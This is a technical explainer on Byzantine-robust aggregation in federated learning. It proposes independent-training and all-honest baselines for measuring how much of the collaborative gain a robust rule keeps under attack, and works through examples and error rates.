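# Does robust aggregation keep the benefits of collaboration under Byzantine attack? Baselines for testing it

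## Learning with peers when some of them may be malicious

In collaborative machine learning, several agents jointly train a model without pooling their data. Each agent works out from its own examples how the model should change, sends that change to a central server or to the other agents, and receives a combined change in return. When a server coordinates the work, this is usually called federated learning. Hospitals are a standard example. Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that few hospitals have enough patients to train a dependable diagnostic model alone, and that data-governance rules forbid them to gather their records in one place.

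Agents that learn together must usually trust each other's contributions, because checking one would require the data of the peer that sent it. The problem is clear when large language models are trained openly over the internet, where strangers may join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run in which, on average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step and 16.9 of them passed a filter against poor or bad-faith submissions. *Agora* (2026), another such system, checks whether a joining machine runs an unmodified copy of the software. The defence with the most theory behind it is to combine the updates with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a minority of false updates can move the result.

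### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the round with a server. The server sends the current parameters θ to all n agents. Each honest agent draws a sample of its own data, computes an estimate xᵢ of the gradient and sends it back. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors and takes the step

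θ ← θ − γ · F(x₁, …, xₙ),

where γ is the step size, and the next round begins. If an agent sends nothing, the server fills in a vector of zeros. In the common variant known as federated averaging, an agent takes several steps on its own data before it reports, and sends the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server may then weight each agent by its number of examples. "Update" covers both kinds of message.

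Without a server, each agent must aggregate vectors itself. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol in which each agent sends its vector to all the others, waits until enough vectors have arrived, and aggregates those. Two agents may receive different sets of messages, so their models can drift apart, and a gradient computed for one model may be useless for another. The protocol therefore includes extra exchanges that bring the honest agents' models closer together.

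The statistical reason to take part at all is that averaging cancels noise. Suppose n agents each send an independent, unbiased estimate of the same quantity, with variance σ². The variance of their average is

Var((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n) = (1/n²) · nσ² = σ²/n.

Averaging the estimates of sixteen agents cuts the variance to a sixteenth and the typical error to a quarter, which is what one agent would get from sixteen times as much data. This holds only if the agents' errors are independent and they all estimate the same quantity. If they estimate different quantities because their data differ, averaging does not remove the difference.

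### Byzantine agents

A Byzantine agent is one that may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and covers faults, such as a crashed process or a miscalibrated scanner, as well as deliberate sabotage. The usual model assumes the worst case, in which Byzantine agents know the aggregation rule and the honest agents' updates, and coordinate with one another. In a peer-to-peer network, they can also send different messages to different peers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call such an adversary omniscient but not omnipotent, because it cannot alter an honest agent's messages or forge their source. The honest agents know at most an upper limit f on the number of Byzantine agents, not which agents are Byzantine.

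One such agent is enough to defeat plain averaging. If five agents train a model with a single parameter, each update is one number. Suppose four honest agents send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.0. The fifth can make the average of all five −10 by sending −54, because the total must be −50 and the others contribute 4.0. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the server uses a linear combination with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine agent can make the output any vector it chooses.

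The median of the same five numbers is 0.9. If the fifth agent sends +54 instead, the median is 1.0. No false value from this agent can push the median outside the range from 0.9 to 1.0.

### Robust aggregation rules

Real updates are vectors with one coordinate per parameter, and the median can be extended to vectors in more than one way. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The geometric median treats the vector as a whole. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) applied it to the average updates of groups of agents, and proved that this method tolerates any fraction of faulty agents safely below one half.

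Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single update that has close neighbours. It ignores the most distant updates when it scores each candidate, because two Byzantine agents can defeat a rule that chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One agent sends a vector so remote that it moves the centre of the whole group away from the honest updates, and the other sends a vector at the new centre, which the rule then selects. Krum prevents this attack as long as n is at least 2f + 3. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.

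*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced centred clipping, which keeps every update but shortens those far from a reference point. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which smooths the updates before another rule combines them.

The table defines each rule and gives its output on the five updates, first when the fifth, malicious update is a crude −54 and then when it is 0.5, just outside the honest range. The settings are f = 1, m = 4 for Multi-Krum, and a reference point of 1.0 with radius 0.5 for centred clipping. The honest mean is 1.00 in both cases.

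| Rule | Definition | Fifth update −54 | Fifth update 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1/n) Σ xᵢ | −10.00 | 0.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value in each coordinate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the other n − 2f | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Geometric median | The point z that minimises Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
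| Krum | Score each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest others; return the update with the lowest score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum | Average the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, often with m = n − f | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Centred clipping | From a reference v (usually the last round's aggregate), shorten each difference xᵢ − v to length τ at most, then add the average of these differences to v | 0.90 | 0.90 |
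| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | Replace each update by the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included, then take the median | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Every robust rule does well against the crude lie, and two return the honest mean exactly. In the second column, Multi-Krum drops the honest 1.4, which looks like the outlier, and keeps the false 0.5, so it ends up further from the honest mean than plain averaging does. No rule could avoid this problem entirely because, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) note in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, nothing distinguishes a Byzantine agent from an honest one with unusual data.

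Definitions also vary slightly between papers, which matters when comparing implementations. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) scores each update on one more neighbour than the table does, which changes Krum's choice from 0.9 to 1.0 on the five updates with −54. With very few agents, some rules become identical or no longer apply. Malkani notes that with four hospitals, one of them an attacker, the trimmed mean equals the median and Krum does not meet its own condition on n.

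### What (f, κ)-robustness guarantees

Allouah and colleagues gave the field a common yardstick for these rules. Let f be less than n/2. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average over S. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the set. The sum on the right, divided by the size of S, is the spread of the set around its own average. Since nobody knows which agents are honest, the inequality has to hold for every set of n − f agents, and so it holds for the honest ones.

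The output stays close to the honest average, relative to how much the honest agents disagree, no matter how large the false updates are. If the honest agents agree exactly, the output must equal their common value. This rules out the trivial defence that Yin and colleagues mention, a server that is unaffected by any attack because it always outputs zero, and so learns nothing.

A smaller κ is better, but no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For five agents, one of them Byzantine, this lower limit is 1/3. Multi-Krum had no proof of robustness until Bareilles and colleagues supplied one. Their bounds put its best possible κ between 1.3 and 4.4 for the same five agents.

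The guarantee covers only a single aggregation step, while training consists of thousands. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a method that keeps no record of who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error, because an attacker can hide a small push in the ordinary noise of every round and let the pushes add up. Their remedy is for each agent to send a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the noise and so limits how large a push an attacker can hide. The guarantee also takes the honest average as its target, which may not suit an agent whose data differ from its peers'.

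The most important gap here is that the guarantee can hold even when collaboration leaves an agent worse off. Suppose the honest updates are independent and unbiased, each with variance σ². An agent that uses only its own update has an expected squared error of σ², while the average of the n − f honest updates has an error of σ²/(n − f). The spread on the right side of the inequality is about σ², so the output may lie at a squared distance of up to κσ² from the honest average. If κ is 4, the guarantee allows an output worse than the agent's own update.

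Constants of that size are normal. Gaucher and colleagues list 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² for the geometric median, which is about 5.1 when a tenth of the agents are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues prove that with mixing, the constant is at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). It is 5.4 when a tenth of the agents are Byzantine, which is no improvement, and 0.84 when one fiftieth are. These constants are upper bounds over all possible inputs, and actual errors can be far smaller. The median in the table is 0.90, and its squared error is only 0.15 times the honest spread. Still, a proof of robustness with κ above 1 does not establish that an honest agent gains anything from its peers.

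### Why an evaluation needs two references

Experiments can leave the same question open when they use the natural test, which compares a robust rule with plain averaging under the same attack. A competent attacker can make plain averaging arbitrarily bad, so beating it shows only that the robust rule avoids collapse, not that an honest agent was right to join.

In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, for instance, 17 agents with very different data learned to recognise handwritten digits, and 4 of them were Byzantine. Under the worst of five attacks, Krum without mixing fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Mixing raised its worst-case accuracy to 70%, still 28 points below the 98% reached in a run with no faulty agents. Neither comparison shows how accurate an honest agent would have been if it had trained alone. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a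 benchmark library that scores a rule by its best accuracy during training under the most damaging attack in the test suite. This is a sensible summary of robustness, but it also lacks a comparison with an agent training alone.

Collaboration may not always beat learning alone. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, trained a word-prediction model on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it, for each user, with a model trained only on that user's posts. Even with no attackers, the jointly trained model was worse for 9% of users when the server averaged the updates, and for 52% when it took the median. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, derive conditions under which full collaboration does worse than learning alone when attackers are present.

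An evaluation therefore needs two baselines. The first is independent training, where each honest agent learns only from its own data; collaboration has to beat this to be worthwhile. The second is the all-honest run, where all n agents follow the protocol and the server takes the plain average, which shows how well collaboration performs without an attack. The difference in performance between the two is the collaborative gain, and a robust rule should be judged by the share of that gain it preserves under attack.

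Suppose an agent reaches 70% accuracy alone, 90% in the all-honest run, and 10% with plain averaging under attack. A robust rule that reaches 89% under the same attack keeps nearly all of the 20-point gain from collaboration. A rule that reaches 78% loses more than half of that gain, but the agent still does better than it would alone. If the rule reaches only 64%, the agent would do better alone, even though the rule beats plain averaging by 54 points.

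Either baseline alone would be misleading. Comparing the rule's 78% only with the all-honest run shows that it fell 12 points short, but not whether collaboration could have added 20 points or 5. If it was 5, the agent did worse by joining than it would have done alone. Comparing the rule only with independent training shows an improvement of 8 points, but not the 12 points lost to the attack. The conclusion can also differ between agents in the same run, as it did among the Reddit users, so an average over agents may show a gain that many of them did not get.

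## Training the reference runs and measuring the gain recovered

Judging whether an honest agent gained by joining the collaboration requires at least independent training and the all-honest run. A full evaluation has six kinds of run, because a poor score under attack can have several causes.

| Run | Agents taking part | Combination | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Each honest agent alone | None | How well does an agent do without peers? |
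| All-honest averaging | All n agents, all honest | Plain average | How much can collaboration add if nobody cheats? |
| Honest-only averaging | The n − f honest agents | Plain average | How well would the honest agents do if they could exclude every attacker? |
| Plain averaging under attack | All n agents, f of them Byzantine | Plain average | Is the attack strong enough to need a defence? |
| Robust rule without attack | All n agents, all honest | Robust rule | What does the defence cost when nobody attacks? |
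| Robust rule under attack | All n agents, f of them Byzantine | Robust rule | What does an honest agent get in the end? |

If the attack barely lowers plain averaging's score, a good score for the robust rule proves little. The robust rule also needs a run without attackers, because it can lose much of the gain from collaboration even when every participant is honest. Malkani trained models on medical data split by hospital or region, including a survival model for breast-cancer patients in six regions. The survival model's score was the percentage of patient pairs it ranked correctly by risk. With every region honest and each defence configured for one attacker, plain averaging scored 82.0, centred clipping 81.9 and Krum only 69.0.

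### Matching the runs

Two runs should differ only in the feature under comparison, so each honest agent must hold the same examples in every run, including the one in which it trains alone. The evaluator must also decide what data, if any, the attackers hold. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, split two image datasets among 60 agents and made up to 40% of them malicious. At 40%, only 36 honest agents remain, so the total honest data shrink as the number of attackers grows. The sample configuration of González and colleagues keeps ten honest agents and adds one to four attackers that hold no data. This keeps the honest data constant, but the evaluator can run all n agents as honest only by setting aside data for the extra agents.

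Every run should start from the same model, which matters most when that model is pretrained. *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022), a suite of seven medical datasets with natural divisions such as hospitals, classifies skin lesions with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A hospital working alone could download the same network. If its baseline started from random parameters instead, the comparison would count the benefit of pretraining as a gain from collaboration.

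To equalize compute, it is fairer to give each agent the same maximum number of local steps in every run than the same number of passes over the data. An independent model trained for the same number of passes may stop too early. For example, FLamby's recipe for predicting heart disease from the pooled records of four hospitals is 50 passes over the data in batches of four. This amounts to about 6,100 steps on the 486 pooled training records, but only 400 on the Swiss hospital's 30 training records. In the sample configuration of González and colleagues, the server makes 800 updates, each time selecting 60% of the agents to take five local steps. An agent therefore takes 2,400 steps on average, and an independent agent should have as many available. In reinforcement learning, the number of interactions with the environment must match as well.

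The test examples must be the same too, and nobody should use them to choose settings. Malkani found that 17 skin-lesion images in FLamby's test data were exact copies of training images, though removing them changed the attack-free scores by less than 0.16 points. Training loss cannot replace a test score. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) splits a model's excess loss into optimization error, which measures how far the model is from the best fit to the training data, and generalization error, the difference between its loss on new data and on the training data. An agent training alone on 30 records can fit them almost perfectly, so its weakness is in the generalization error, which training loss does not include.

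Whose test data to use depends on the question. An agent deciding whether to join cares about its own data distribution, and a common test can overstate its gain. The simulation by Allouah and colleagues of personalised learning under attack gives a sense of the size of this effect. In its default setting there are 500 honest agents, each with 20 numbers drawn from its own distribution. The standard deviation is 15 within each distribution and 2 between the agents' true means. These settings imply the following expected squared errors:

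| Target of the estimate | Agent alone | Average of the honest agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own mean | 11.25 | 4.01 | 7.24 |
| The mean of all honest agents | 15.24 | 0.02 | 15.22 |

The gain doubles when the target is the group's mean, even though the data and the estimates are the same. Cyffers and colleagues average each model's score over the test sets of all hospitals, even when a single hospital trained the model. Their comparison therefore measures how well a hospital's model works across all the hospitals, which is a harder test than how well it works on that hospital's own patients.

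The rule for scoring a run also matters, because accuracy can swing widely during an attack. In the example that comes with the ByzFL software package, three honest agents and one attacker train a digit classifier with a trimmed mean, and accuracy at four successive checks is 93.2%, 85.9%, 95.4% and 91.9%. González and colleagues base their worst-case score on the best check on the test data, which hides such dips and makes unstable runs look better than they are. Malkani averages the last three checks. The evaluator has to apply the same rule to the independent agents, whichever rule is chosen.

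Random seeds determine the initial parameters, the order of the examples and any random choices by the attacker. Runs with the same seed share some of this randomness, so the difference between them is usually less noisy than the difference between runs with different seeds. But if all agents draw from one stream of random numbers, removing an agent changes the draws of the others, even with the same seed. Malkani had each excluded hospital continue to draw its batches without training on them. The remaining hospitals then processed identical batches with and without the attacker, except when the attack drew random noise from the same stream. Using separate random generators for each agent and for the attacker avoids the problem.

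### Tuning the independent baseline

Settings that suit a collaboration may not suit an agent alone. Averaging reduces the noise in each step, so a group can often take larger steps than a single agent with the same batch size. A lone agent also reuses its few examples many times and eventually overfits, memorising them while its score on new data falls. When Cyffers and colleagues let each hospital train a shared model for 100 more steps on its own data, the average score improved for heart disease and skin lesions but fell slightly for tumour detection, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

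The independent baseline therefore needs its own search over step size, number of steps and regularisation (penalties that discourage the model from fitting noise), with as many trials as the collaborative runs get. It also needs early stopping, in which the agent holds back some training examples as validation data, checks its score on them during training, and keeps the model with the best score. This is difficult for the smallest agents. A tenth of the Swiss hospital's 30 records is three patients, so cross-validation, which uses each record for validation in turn, works better there.

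FLamby's local baselines were tuned less than this. Cyffers and colleagues tuned the model's settings on the pooled data of all hospitals and reused them for each hospital alone, but they searched for suitable step sizes for every federated method. A hospital training alone would not have the pooled data, and there is no reason to expect the best settings for 486 records to be the best for 30.

A badly tuned solo baseline makes collaboration look better than it is. Suppose an agent training alone could reach 70% accuracy with careful tuning, but the evaluator's baseline reaches only 62%. A robust run that scores 68% under attack then appears to gain the agent 6 points, although the agent would do 2 points better alone.

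Poor settings can also make the collaborative reference unreliable. When Malkani used FLamby's published settings for plain averaging without an attacker, the model was still improving after the prescribed 15 rounds on the heart-disease data, and 10 of 20 runs collapsed on the breast-cancer data. Malkani therefore kept the step size for heart disease but trained for 106 rounds, and for breast cancer cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.003 and trained for 243 rounds. Malkani chose these settings using a tenth of the training data, held back for validation. Without these changes, slow convergence or a collapse could have been mistaken for a failure of robustness.

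### Choosing the ceiling

Two honest runs can serve as the upper reference. All-honest averaging shows what the group would have achieved if the attackers had been honest and contributed their data, so it is the right reference for measuring how much the group loses in total by having attackers. Honest-only averaging shows what the group could achieve by identifying and ignoring every attacker. It is the fairer standard for an aggregation rule, since no rule can recover data that an attacker never shared.

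The gap between the two references depends on what the attackers would have contributed. On Malkani's skin-lesion data, one of six centres holds 53% of the training images. Plain averaging with equal weights scored 49.6% with all six centres and about 39% without the largest. Removing two of the other centres at a time lowered the score by only 0.8 points on average. If the largest centre attacks, any aggregation rule would therefore look poor against the all-honest run, even if it excluded the attack perfectly. Both references are worth training because later analysis can use them to split the shortfall into its causes.

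An evaluator also has to decide how to weight the agents in the honest average. On the heart-disease data, weighting each hospital by its number of patients raised the all-honest score from 70.9% to 74.3%. If the ceiling used one weighting and the robust rule used the other, the comparison would mix the effect of the weights with the effect of the defence. Finally, every score should cover the same honest agents. If the all-honest average includes the test results of agents that turn malicious in the attacked run, part of the difference comes from a change in which agents are scored.

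### The share of the gain recovered

Let I be the score of independent training, H the score of the chosen honest reference, and R the score of the robust rule under attack, with higher scores better. Then

share of the gain recovered = (R − I) / (H − I).

The denominator is the collaborative gain, and the numerator is the part of it that remains under attack. A share of 0 means that the agent does as well as it would alone, and a share of 1 means that it does as well as in the honest reference. For errors or losses, where lower is better, both differences change sign. The share also depends on the scale used, so squared and unsquared errors can give different shares for the same runs.

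In an invented example, independent training reaches 70% accuracy, all-honest averaging 84%, honest-only averaging 83%, the robust rule under attack 80%, and plain averaging under attack 35%.

| Reference | Collaborative gain | Gain left with the robust rule | Share recovered | Share with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-honest, 84 | 14 points | 10 points | 10/14 = 71% | −35/14 = −250% |
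| Honest-only, 83 | 13 points | 10 points | 10/13 = 77% | −35/13 = −269% |

The robust rule keeps most of the gain. If an evaluator used plain averaging under attack as the lower reference, the figure would be higher, at (80 − 35)/(84 − 35), or 92%. A stronger attack on plain averaging would move it even closer to 100% without changing what the honest agents received under the robust rule.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, uses a ratio of the same form. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 as "performance gap recovered". The weak model's score replaces the score from independent training, and the strong model's score after training on correct labels replaces the score from the honest run.

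### Where the ratio fails

Errors in either reference tend to inflate the robust rule's share. Poor tuning lowers a reference's score, and when the robust run scores between the two references, lowering either one raises the share. If poor tuning lowers the independent score in the example from 70 to 62, the share against the all-honest run rises from 71% to 18/22, or 82%. If it instead lowers the all-honest score from 84 to 81, the share rises to 10/11, or 91%.

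The share of the gain recovered is unstable when the gain is small. Suppose an agent scores 82.0 alone, 83.0 in the honest reference and 82.5 with the robust rule under attack, so the rule recovers 50% of the gain. The share would be 100% if the honest reference score were half a point lower and 33% if it were half a point higher. The order of the training examples alone can cause differences of this size.

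When honest collaboration does worse than independent training, the denominator is negative and the ratio loses its meaning. For example, if an agent scores 70 alone, 68 in the honest reference and 66 under attack, the formula gives (−4)/(−2) = 200%, even though the agent ended up 4 points worse off than training alone. In such cases, the evaluator should report that there was no gain to recover instead of giving a share.

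Values below 0 or above 1 can also be correct. A negative share with a positive denominator means the agent would have done better alone. A share can exceed 1 because plain averaging is not always the best way to combine honest updates. On Malkani's heart-disease data with no attacker, centred clipping scored 73.4%, against 70.9% for the equally weighted average. Cutting values off at 0 or 1 would hide the harm to the agent or the weakness of the reference.

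An average over agents can hide those that do worse by collaborating. In another invented example, three agents score 60, 70 and 80 alone, and 72, 75 and 78 when collaborating under attack with a robust rule. The average rises by 5 points, but the third agent loses 2. The lowest score would also hide this loss, since it rises from 60 to 72. The evaluator needs each agent's score under attack minus its independent score, the lowest of these differences, and the number of agents for which the difference is negative.

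Malkani's results show how much the average can differ from the worst case. One attack on the heart-disease data hid the false update within the normal spread of the honest ones. It was the mildest attack on average, but with the median, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points. Even without an attacker, weighting by patient numbers raised the average by 3.4 points but lowered the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6% to 63.0%.

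Results for single agents are noisy, however, and the worst of several noisy results will look bad partly by chance. The Swiss hospital has 16 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by more than 6 points. In the breast-cancer data, the Canadian region has one death among its test patients. Malkani excludes regions with fewer than three test deaths from the worst-region score. This is reasonable for a summary, but it drops the small participants that may have the most to gain from collaboration, so the full table should still include their results and sample sizes.

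### Putting an interval around the share

The raw differences R − I, H − I and H − R should come first in any report, in points and with their intervals. They remain meaningful when the ratio does not. For the share itself, pairing by seed helps a great deal. Write ρ for the share and SE for the standard error of an average over seeds. If the gain is large compared with its own noise, then approximately

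SE(ρ) ≈ SE(R − ρH − (1 − ρ)I) / |H − I|.

The coefficients of R, H and I add up to zero, so a seed that raises all three scores by the same amount doesn't change the share. The formula also shows why the share is imprecise when the gain is small. Suppose the runs are unpaired, each kind of run has five seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the share is 71%. With a gain of 14 points, the standard error of the share is about 4 percentage points. With a gain of 2 points, it is about 28, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none of the gain to more than all of it.

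A bootstrap interval does not rely on this approximation. The evaluator

1. draws seeds at random with replacement, as many as there were in the experiment, and keeps all the runs of a drawn seed together;
2. averages I, H and R over the drawn seeds and computes the share from these averages;
3. repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Dividing the averages is safer than averaging each seed's share, because one seed with a tiny gain could dominate the result. The interval should come from resampling seeds rather than agents, because agents in the same run share a model and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. If some resamples produce a gain near or below zero, the interval for the share is unreliable and the conclusion has to be based on the raw differences.

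Bootstrapping cannot make up for too few runs. The sample configuration of González and colleagues uses three seeds, which allow only ten different resamples. FLamby's results mostly come from five runs. Malkani used 20 seeds in most experiments and gives 95% intervals for paired differences, which often extend less than a point on either side.

Results under attack can vary so much between runs that even an accurate average describes them poorly. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that the coordinate-wise median reaches 52.8% accuracy, plus or minus 33.7 points, under an attack that sends vectors opposed to the honest average. This spread suggests that some runs learned well and others collapsed. An agent that joins gets the result of only one run, so the evaluator should report every seed's score and count how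 many fell below independent training.

### What current benchmark suites include

No suite among the three most relevant ones provides both independent training and robust rules under attack.

| Suite | Independent training | Honest collaboration | Robust rules under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLamby | Yes, with settings tuned on pooled data | Yes | No |
| Blades | None described | Yes, with 0% malicious agents | Yes, with up to 40% malicious agents |
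| ByzFL | None described | Not in the sample configuration | Yes, with one to four attackers beside ten honest agents |

FLamby comes closest to measuring the collaborative gain, and its results show that the gain can't be assumed. Cyffers and colleagues found that some federated methods beat local training on the kidney-tumour and skin-lesion data, but they saw no sign of a benefit on three of the other datasets, though the caption to their results is more favourable to collaboration. The hospitals in those three datasets may still have had something to learn from each other, since several federated methods failed to converge on one dataset and the limit on training rounds may have held others back. But until someone trains a better honest reference on these datasets, the share of the gain recovered would have no usable denominator there.

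Blades makes it easy to run the same rule with and without attackers. One of its example configurations runs plain averaging and the median, each with zero and with five malicious agents, so Li and colleagues can show how far accuracy falls from the case with no attackers. Because the malicious agents replace honest ones, part of the fall may come from losing the honest agents' data. Measuring that part would require a run with only the remaining honest agents.

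Malkani combined the two lines of work by attacking models on three of FLamby's datasets, with matched honest-only runs for each attacker. Malkani also estimated what a hospital loses by staying out, with figures as high as 34.4 points on the heart-disease data and 42.0 on the skin-lesion data. These figures compare the full group's model with one trained by the other hospitals, both tested on the absent hospital's patients. However, a hospital that stays out could still train on its own records. The figures therefore show how much worse a model can perform for a hospital that did not help train it, and they may greatly exceed the gain over independent training.

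Adding the missing baseline, in which each honest agent trains alone, takes little code but some care. ByzFL's documentation lists aggregation rules, attacks and a training pipeline. In the package's example, the server's model replaces each honest agent's model before every step, so no agent develops its own. Setting the number of honest agents to one would not produce this baseline, because the function that distributes the data would give that agent the entire dataset. The evaluator should first divide the data among all the honest agents, save the division for use in every run, and then train a separate model on each agent's part with no exchange between agents.

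## How much of the gain can be recovered when honest agents have similar data

The benefit of collaboration is easiest to calculate when all honest agents sample the same distribution and want to estimate its mean. Each round of training involves the same problem, because the aggregation rule must estimate an average gradient from noisy reports. The mean is also the simplest kind of trained model, since it is the parameter that minimises the expected squared distance to a new sample. A limit on what any rule can recover here therefore also applies to any method meant to work for all learning problems.

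### Estimating one mean together

Suppose n agents each hold m independent samples with mean μ and variance σ². An agent working alone averages its own samples, with expected squared error σ²/m. If all n agents are honest, the average of their reports has expected squared error σ²/(nm). In units of σ²/m, these errors are 1 and 1/n, so the collaborative gain is 1 − 1/n.

If f of the agents are Byzantine, the average of the n − f honest reports has an error of σ²/((n − f)m), and the output of a robust rule lies within a squared distance of about κσ²/m of that average. The best rules have a κ of order f/n, so the total error is of order

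(1/n + f/n) · σ²/m = (f + 1)/n · σ²/m.

Allouah and colleagues point out that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor when only bounded variance is assumed. This lower bound comes from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

### How rare values give attackers cover

The proof compares a "constant" world, where every sample is 0, with a "rare-value" world, where a sample is usually 0 but has a small probability p of taking a large value, set so that the variance is σ². The probability p is chosen so that an honest agent has probability ε of drawing the large value at least once in its m samples. In the rare-value world, about a fraction ε of the agents therefore honestly report an average above 0. In the constant world, Byzantine agents making up a fraction ε can send the same reports.

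With 100 samples per agent and ε = 0.1, p is about 0.001 and the large value is about 31σ. The true mean is 0 in the constant world and 0.032σ in the rare-value world. The reports look alike in both worlds, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.016σ in one of them. The error occurs in the rare-value world if the rule discards the unusual reports, and in the constant world if it keeps them. The squared distance between the two means is about ε · σ²/m, which is where the term f/n comes from.

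False reports are harder to hide among honest ones when extreme values are rarer than this. The average of an agent's m samples then nearly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ/√m, known as the standard error. If the server takes the median and a tenth of the reports are huge false values, the result is the point below which 55.6% of the honest reports lie, instead of 50%. That point is only 0.14 standard errors from the centre. For small ε, the shift is about 1.25ε standard errors, so the squared error it adds is proportional to ε² rather than ε.

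No other rule can avoid a shift of this size. If two bell curves have centres 0.28 standard errors apart, they overlap so much that attackers who make up a tenth of the agents can make the reports look the same in both cases. Any estimate is then at least 0.14 standard errors from one of the two centres. Yin and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound for Gaussian data, and show that robust training can match it, up to logarithmic factors, when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The squared error is then about

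(1/n + (f/n)²) · σ²/m.

They state their rate as a distance, so it has to be squared for this comparison. They use n for the number of samples on each machine and m for the number of machines. The table gives the rates in units of σ²/m, without constants or logarithms.

| Assumption about the samples | Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | Best possible rule | 1/n + f/n |
| Bounded variance and skewness | Median | 1/n + (f/n)² + 1/m |
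| Sub-exponential tails | Trimmed mean | 1/n + (f/n)² |

Skewness here measures how much the largest deviations from the mean dominate the rest. Using the median requires a limit on skewness because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging m samples removes most of the lopsidedness, and the 1/m term accounts for what is left. This term matters when agents have few samples. With 20 agents and 10 samples each, it is 0.1, twice the error of the all-honest average. The trimmed mean avoids this term but requires the stronger assumption of sub-exponential tails, meaning that the probability of a value falls at least exponentially with its distance from the mean.

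The rates for bounded variance and for lighter tails are consistent. Zhu and colleagues choose the rare value to suit m and ε, so their worst case is a different distribution for each sample size. For any fixed distribution with bounded skewness, enough samples per agent give the faster rate. An evaluator can look at the honest updates to judge which rate is more relevant. If a few honest agents regularly send updates far from the rest, the bounded-variance rate is the safer guide.

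### Twenty agents, two of them Byzantine

For n = 20 and f = 2, the formulas give the following errors, again with constants and logarithms dropped. The share of the gain recovered is relative to the all-honest run.

| Run | Squared error | Square root | Share on squared error | Share on the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| All honest, plain average | 0.05 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |
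| Under attack, bounded variance only | 0.15 | 0.39 | 89% | 79% |
| Under attack, lighter tails | 0.06 | 0.24 | 99% | 97% |

The 89% is (1 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.05), and the 79% is the same calculation on the square roots of these errors, so the evaluator has to state which scale they used. Squared error is more like a loss, because a smooth loss near its minimum grows with the squared distance from the best parameters. With plain averaging, six or seven honest agents would reach an error of 0.15, and about 17 would reach 0.06.

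These figures show how the error depends on n and f, but not its actual size. If the honest reports follow a bell curve exactly and the server takes the median, the error is about 0.10 when both attackers always send huge positive values, and roughly 0.16 when they know the true mean and push the median in the more harmful direction each time. An error of 0.16 is nearly three times the 0.06 in the table, and it lowers the share of the gain recovered, measured by squared error, from 99% to 88%.

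General guarantees are weaker still. With these numbers, no rule can have a κ below 2/16, or 0.125, and even that value guarantees only an error of at most 0.34, which means recovering at least 70% of the gain. The constants proved for actual rules are often larger, and can be too large to guarantee any gain.

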